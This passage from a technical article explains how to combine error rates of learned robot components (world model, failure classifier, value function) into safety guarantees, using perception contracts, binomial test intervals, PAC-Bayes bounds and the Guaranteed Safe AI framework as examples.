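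The sum is no longer valid if the situations the robot faces differ from the recorded ones. Suppose 1% of the recorded situations show a steeply tilted bag, and the classifier is wrong in all of these and right in all others, so its error rate is 1%. If a new task policy tilts the bag steeply 30% of the time, the same classifier is wrong in 30% of decisions, and the combined limit for the three parts rises from 3% to 32%.

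A similar mismatch can arise between the parts, because value learning applies the classifier to predicted latent states. If the classifier is wrong on 1% of encoded real images but 10% of predicted states, the sum has to include the 10% error rate.

The exact probability of at least one mistake is the sum of these probabilities:

- The world model makes a mistake.
- The world model is right, but the classifier makes a mistake.
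- Both are right, but the value function makes a mistake.

The classifier's guarantee therefore only has to cover the states that a correct world model passes to the classifier, and the value function's guarantee only has to cover cases in which the world model and classifier are both right. Each guarantee must cover those cases in the proportions in which the robot meets them during operation.

### Multiplying failure rates

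If the three parts' mistakes were independent, one could multiply their chances of being right. The chance of at least one mistake would then be 1 − 0.99³ = 2.97%, barely below the 3% from adding their error rates. Independence matters much more when the parts back each other up. Suppose a robot has three alarms that each miss 1% of dangerous situations. If the misses are independent, all three alarms fail in one dangerous situation in a million.

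Suppose all three alarms use the same latent state, and the encoder sometimes omits an obstacle's position from it. If only a tenth of each alarm's misses come from this shared cause, all three fail together in at least one dangerous situation in 1,000. The product of the three rates is too low by a factor of at least 1,000.

Engineers call this a common-mode failure. *Towards Safe World Models* lists shared representations and shared data as its causes in systems that use one model both to predict and to evaluate or act. A latent safety filter is built much the same way, since its classifier and value function depend on the same encoder and largely on the same recordings.

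In one simulated experiment by Nakamura and colleagues, in which an arm lifts a green block from between two red ones, even the task policy shared the filter's world model. The policy came from DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns behaviour from imagined sequences, and the filter used the same world model with its weights frozen. If that model wrongly predicts that a movement is safe for the red blocks, the policy can learn the movement and the filter can approve it.

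Assuming independence also simplifies formal analysis. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) studies an experimental Boeing system that steers an airplane along the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet estimates the plane's sideways position and heading from a camera image. In a test on 11,108 images, it chose the right category for position in 84.2% of the images taken on the centre line, and for heading in 67.5% of the images taken while the plane pointed straight ahead.

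Păsăreanu and colleagues treated the two estimates as independent to keep the model simple. For a plane that is on the line and pointing straight ahead, this assumption implies that both estimates are right 56.8% of the time. Without it, the accuracy rates of the individual estimates would allow anything from 51.7% to 67.5%. The researchers note that counting the two estimates' errors jointly would be more precise.

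### Assumptions that fit together

Assume-guarantee reasoning is the standard way to combine statements about a system's parts into a statement about the whole system. For each part, the statement has the form "if the input satisfies condition A, the output satisfies condition B". These statements can be combined if each part's output condition implies the next part's input condition.

The simplest pipeline for robots that rely on learned perception has two components, a perception model and a controller. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) designs a barrier-type controller that stays safe despite errors in the state estimate, and relates the worst-case error of a learned perception model to how densely its training data cover the states. The controller's design assumes that the perception error stays within a limit,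 and the perception model has to meet that limit.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, let this limit vary with the state. A perception contract assigns to every true state a set of estimates that the perception system is allowed to output. The proof of safety has two conditions:

- **Conformance:** in every state the system can reach, and under all the environmental conditions considered, the actual estimate lies in the allowed set.
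- **Correctness:** the controller keeps the system safe whichever estimates from the allowed sets it receives.

They applied this to a simulated aircraft that lands by camera, starting 2.3 km from the touchdown point. The perception software finds marked points on the runway and uses them to calculate the aircraft's position and orientation. Ambient light and sun angle varied. An algorithm learned a contract from about 40,000 samples and removed lighting conditions until it could prove correctness for the rest.

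The researchers proved correctness but not conformance, because the learned contract contained only 92.4% of the sampled estimates. In simulation, all 30 landings under the remaining lighting conditions met the safety requirement. Under the removed conditions, 8 of 10 landings violated it, so the method did find lighting in which the system is unreliable.

The proof does not fully cover those 30 landings, because about 1.4% of the estimates, or roughly 14 per landing, fell outside the contract. One landing also left the region it should have stayed in according to the proof. It was still safe because the controller tolerated more error than the contract allowed. Without the proof, 30 successes in 30 trials support a failure rate below 9.5% with 95% confidence.

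The same pattern held in a second case, a drone flying through gates, although the contract contained only 72.4% of the sampled estimates. All 20 simulated flights under the approved conditions were safe, and 19 of 20 under other conditions were unsafe.

### Failure probabilities that depend on the start

When conformance can't reach 100%, one can put a failure probability into the statement. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, divide a journey into stages. For each stage they prove that if the starting states satisfy a condition, the stage fails with a probability of at most ε, and the runs that don't fail satisfy another condition at the end. If the end condition of one stage implies the start condition of the next, the two together fail with a probability of at most

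1 − (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂)

This does not require the failures to be independent, although it looks like the formula for independent failures, because ε₂ applies to the runs that got through the first stage.

In a small example from the paper, a system can be in one of two working states. A stage fails with a probability of 20% from the first state and 10% from the second. If neither starting state has a probability above 70%, the stage fails with a probability of at most 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 10% = 17%. (The paper gives 15%, which is too low for these numbers.) The runs that survive a stage also meet the 70% condition, so the same limit applies to every later stage. The limit on the total probability of failure is therefore 31% after two stages and 84% after ten.

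Watson and colleagues also returned to TaxiNet and separated bright images from dark ones. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images and 54% of the dark ones. The table gives the highest probability that the plane strays too far from the centre line during two 20-step stages. Each starting condition holds with a probability of at least 90%.

| Light in the two stages | Starts on the line, pointing straight | Starts on the far right |
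|---|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% | 21.5% |
| Bright, dark | 32.3% | 45.2% |
| Dark, bright | 36.8% | 45.5% |
| Dark, dark | 55.1% | 61.3% |
| One error rate for all images | 30.7% | 39.9% |

The guarantee in the last row covers an average over situations, so its limit of 30.7% is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for the dark. The last column shows why the end of one stage has to match the start of the next. The limit is 3.0% for a plane that starts on the line, but 21.5% if an earlier stage leaves it on the far right.

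These figures describe a simplified model with a few categories of position and heading, and were calculated as if the error rates measured on the images were exact. Păsăreanu and colleagues, whose approach Watson and colleagues extend, say that the images must be representative and the conditions must not change. They also tried to account for the uncertainty in the measured error rates, but the calculation finished within the two-hour limit only for up to four steps.

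A contract specifies which estimates are allowed for each true state, but a running system has access only to the estimate. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) therefore uses a contract in reverse, with a neural network that takes an estimate and predicts the set of true states that could have produced it. The controller then acts as if the riskiest of these were the true state. This resembles treating a latent state as the least safe physical state in its fiber.

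Miao and colleagues tested the method on simulated cars with vision-based cruise control, in 45 scenarios where the original system was unsafe. The correction made 33 safe, and the corrected scenarios took only 2.8% longer on average. They suggest that conformance may have failed in the other 12, meaning the true state lay outside the set the network had learned.

One can read the worst-case bound on the safety value as a chain of this kind, with ε_f as the world model's guarantee and ε_ℓ as the classifier's. But a contract compares an estimate with a true quantity, such as the distance to a runway, and for the Skittles bag, nobody can say what each of the 98,304 latent numbers should be. Developers can compare a predicted latent state with the one the encoder later computes, but that doesn't test the encoder.

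### Testing the assembled robot

A test of the complete robot covers the errors of all its parts at once, including any that nobody has thought of, but it requires many trials. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 independent trials without a failure, because a robot that fails 1% of the time would get through that many only about 5% of the time. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 such trials.

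At one minute per lift, 2,995 lifts take about 50 hours, and someone has to put the sweets back after each one. A robot that lifts ten bags a day and fails on 0.1% of lifts would still spill about once every 100 days.

The tests of the original latent safety filter were much smaller. The table adds exact 95% binomial intervals to Nakamura and colleagues' results. Each interval contains every failure rate at which the probability of at least as many failures as were observed, and the probability of at most as many, are both at least 2.5%.

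| | Failed trials | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real arm, no filter | 11 of 15 | 73% | 45% to 92% |
| Real arm, with filter | 4 of 15 | 27% | 8% to 55% |
| Simulated arm, no filter | 18 of 50 | 36% | 23% to 51% |
| Simulated arm, with filter | 10 of 50 | 20% | 10% to 34% |

The results on the real arm are good evidence that the filter helped. If it had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2.7% of the time. The size of the benefit is much less certain, since the true reduction could be anything from about 11 to 69 percentage points. Spills were also smaller with the filter. The worst was 24% of the bag, while without the filter the arm often emptied about 85%.

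Neither result supports a claim that the filtered robot is safe. The true spill rate with the filter could be above 50%. Even 15 lifts without a spill would have supported only a claim that the rate is below 18%. The researchers also counted only trials in which the robot grasped the bag.

In the simulation, a difference at least as large as that between 18 and 10 failures would arise by chance about 12% of the time if the two sets of trials were independent. The evidence may be stronger, because both sets seem to have used the same 50 starting arrangements of the blocks. If the filter prevented eight failures and caused none, the probability is 0.8%, but the totals aren't enough to tell whether it did.

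Nakamura and colleagues also compared their latent safety filter with one that estimates the risk of a violation instead of a safety value. With a strict threshold, the risk-based filter failed in 22% of the simulated trials, which is indistinguishable from 20%. It left the task unfinished in another 70%, while the latent safety filter left none unfinished.

### When the task policy or the environment changes

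A measured failure rate depends on the combination of task policy, filter and environment. The 11 spills came from a policy trained on 100 demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed so that nothing could fall out. A second policy, trained on 100 careful lifts, spilled a single Skittle in one of 15 trials without the filter and a single Skittle in one of 15 with it.

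The same filter had an observed spill rate of 27% with one policy and 7% with the other. The interval for the 7% rate runs from 0.2% to 32%, so the trials show that the filter didn't interfere with a good policy, but not that it made this policy safer. A policy that exploits weaknesses in the filter could have a higher spill rate than either.

A change in the environment can invalidate a test result. Suppose 299 successful lifts have shown a spill rate below 1%, and in a new household 5% of the bags are of a kind that never appeared in the tests. If nothing is known about how the robot handles these bags, it could spill all of them, so the upper limit on the spill rate rises to 0.95 × 1% + 5% = 5.95%. The filter's failure with M&M bags shows that this worst case is plausible. Retraining the encoder, the world model or the value function also produces a new system, so the count of trials restarts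 at zero.

### Bounds for environments the robot has not seen

A test result can cover new environments if the tested environments are a random sample. PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) bounds are one way to use such a sample. Hsu, Ren and colleagues (2022) use them in *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, which combines a safety filter for camera-equipped robots with a guarantee for unseen environments.

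The bound applies to a robot that draws its policy at random from a distribution Q. The designer chooses a starting distribution Q₀ in advance, then adjusts it to get Q after training in N random environments. With a probability of at least 1 − δ over the choice of environments,

failure rate in new environments ≤ observed failure rate + √( (KL(Q, Q₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far training has moved the policies from where they started. A policy that has adapted closely to its training environments may succeed because of their peculiarities, so it gets a larger penalty. This penalty lets the designer use the same environments for training and for the guarantee.

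For example, suppose the robot failed in 5% of 1,000 training environments, the divergence is 10 and δ is 0.01. The penalty is 9.7 percentage points, so the guaranteed upper limit on the failure rate is 14.7%. With 10,000 environments the limit would be 8.2%, and with 50 it would be 47%. Failure rates in new environments are usually well below the limit. If the designer tested the robot in another 1,000 environments, used only for testing, and it again failed in 5% of them, an exact binomial limit at the same confidence would be about 6.8%.

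Such a bound requires no assumptions about the encoder, classifier or value function, but new environments must come from the same distribution as the training ones. Nakamura and colleagues trained their bag filter with one kind of bag on one table, which counts as a single environment regardless of how many recordings they made. N is therefore 1, and the formula gives a limit above 100%.

### Tracing a failure back to its cause

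A test of the whole robot shows how often it fails but not which part to improve. *Towards Safe World Models*, which draws on 163 works, asks how an error in a learned model of the environment becomes an unsafe decision, and what evidence supports the connection. It divides the process into six stages:

| Stage in the survey | In a latent safety filter |
|---|---|
| Data and observations | Recordings, labels and camera images |
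| State and memory | The encoder and its latent state |
| Dynamics and imagination | The dynamics model |
| Evaluation and planning | The failure classifier and the value function |
| Action and control | The switching rule and the safety policy |
| Feedback and update | New observations, recalibration and retraining |

In the survey's example, a robot approaches an obstacle that is hidden from view. Its internal state no longer includes the obstacle, so its model predicts a clear path and its planner chooses that path. A delay in carrying out the commands then leaves too little time to stop. Each later stage works as designed given its input, so a check of the planner alone would find nothing wrong.

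The last stage, retraining, is easy to overlook because it lies outside the chain of three learned parts. If developers retrain a filter on recordings made while it was running, those recordings contain few accidents of the kind it prevents, so the next world model has less data on them.

The survey also separates evidence about a model's predictions from evidence about plans, behaviour and actual operation, and warns that accurate predictions alone don't establish safety. Most error rates in research on latent safety filters are for predictions or classifications. The spill counts measure behaviour, but in laboratories rather than in everyday use.

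Where an exact solution exists, as for the Dubins car, researchers can trace errors by replacing one learned part at a time with its exact counterpart. They can't do this for the Skittles bag, which has no exact parts to swap in. Even where the method works, its results can mislead, because errors can cancel. Suppose a filter misjudges 2% of states when only its world model is learned, 2% when only its classifier is learned, and 1% when both are. Replacing either learned part with an exact one would then raise the error rate from 1% to 2%.

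### The same three parts in Guaranteed Safe AI

A proposal for AI systems in general has the same problem. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that developers of powerful AI systems should provide a quantitative safety guarantee with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

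In a latent safety filter, the encoder and dynamics model serve as the world model, and the failure classifier serves as the specification. The value function serves as the verifier, but it provides an estimate instead of a proof. A real verifier would remove the value function's error from the bound on the safety value, but the errors of the world model and failure classifier would remain.

Critics object that such a proof is only as reliable as the world model, so it depends on how accurate the model is in situations outside its training data. Supporters reply that a good model of the rules is often easier to learn than good behaviour. For instance, a network can learn which chess moves are legal far more easily than how to play well. Developers could measure how often the learned rules are wrong and then prove, relative to those rules, that a chess program can't lose within a given number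 of moves. Human testers, by contrast, can only check the strategies they think of.

The example supports the approach where the rules are simple and losing is clearly defined. A soft bag meets neither condition, so both its dynamics and the meaning of "spilled" have to be learned from data. A low average error rate is also less reassuring when a program searches for the best option, because the search favours options that the model overrates, as does the value function's maximum over actions.

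Supporters add that a system can compare the model's predictions with what happens and shut down as soon as they differ. Cao and Bansal use this mismatch to make their filter more cautious. Shutting down may not prevent a failure, though, because a robot that stops with a half-tipped bag of sweets in its gripper may still spill them.
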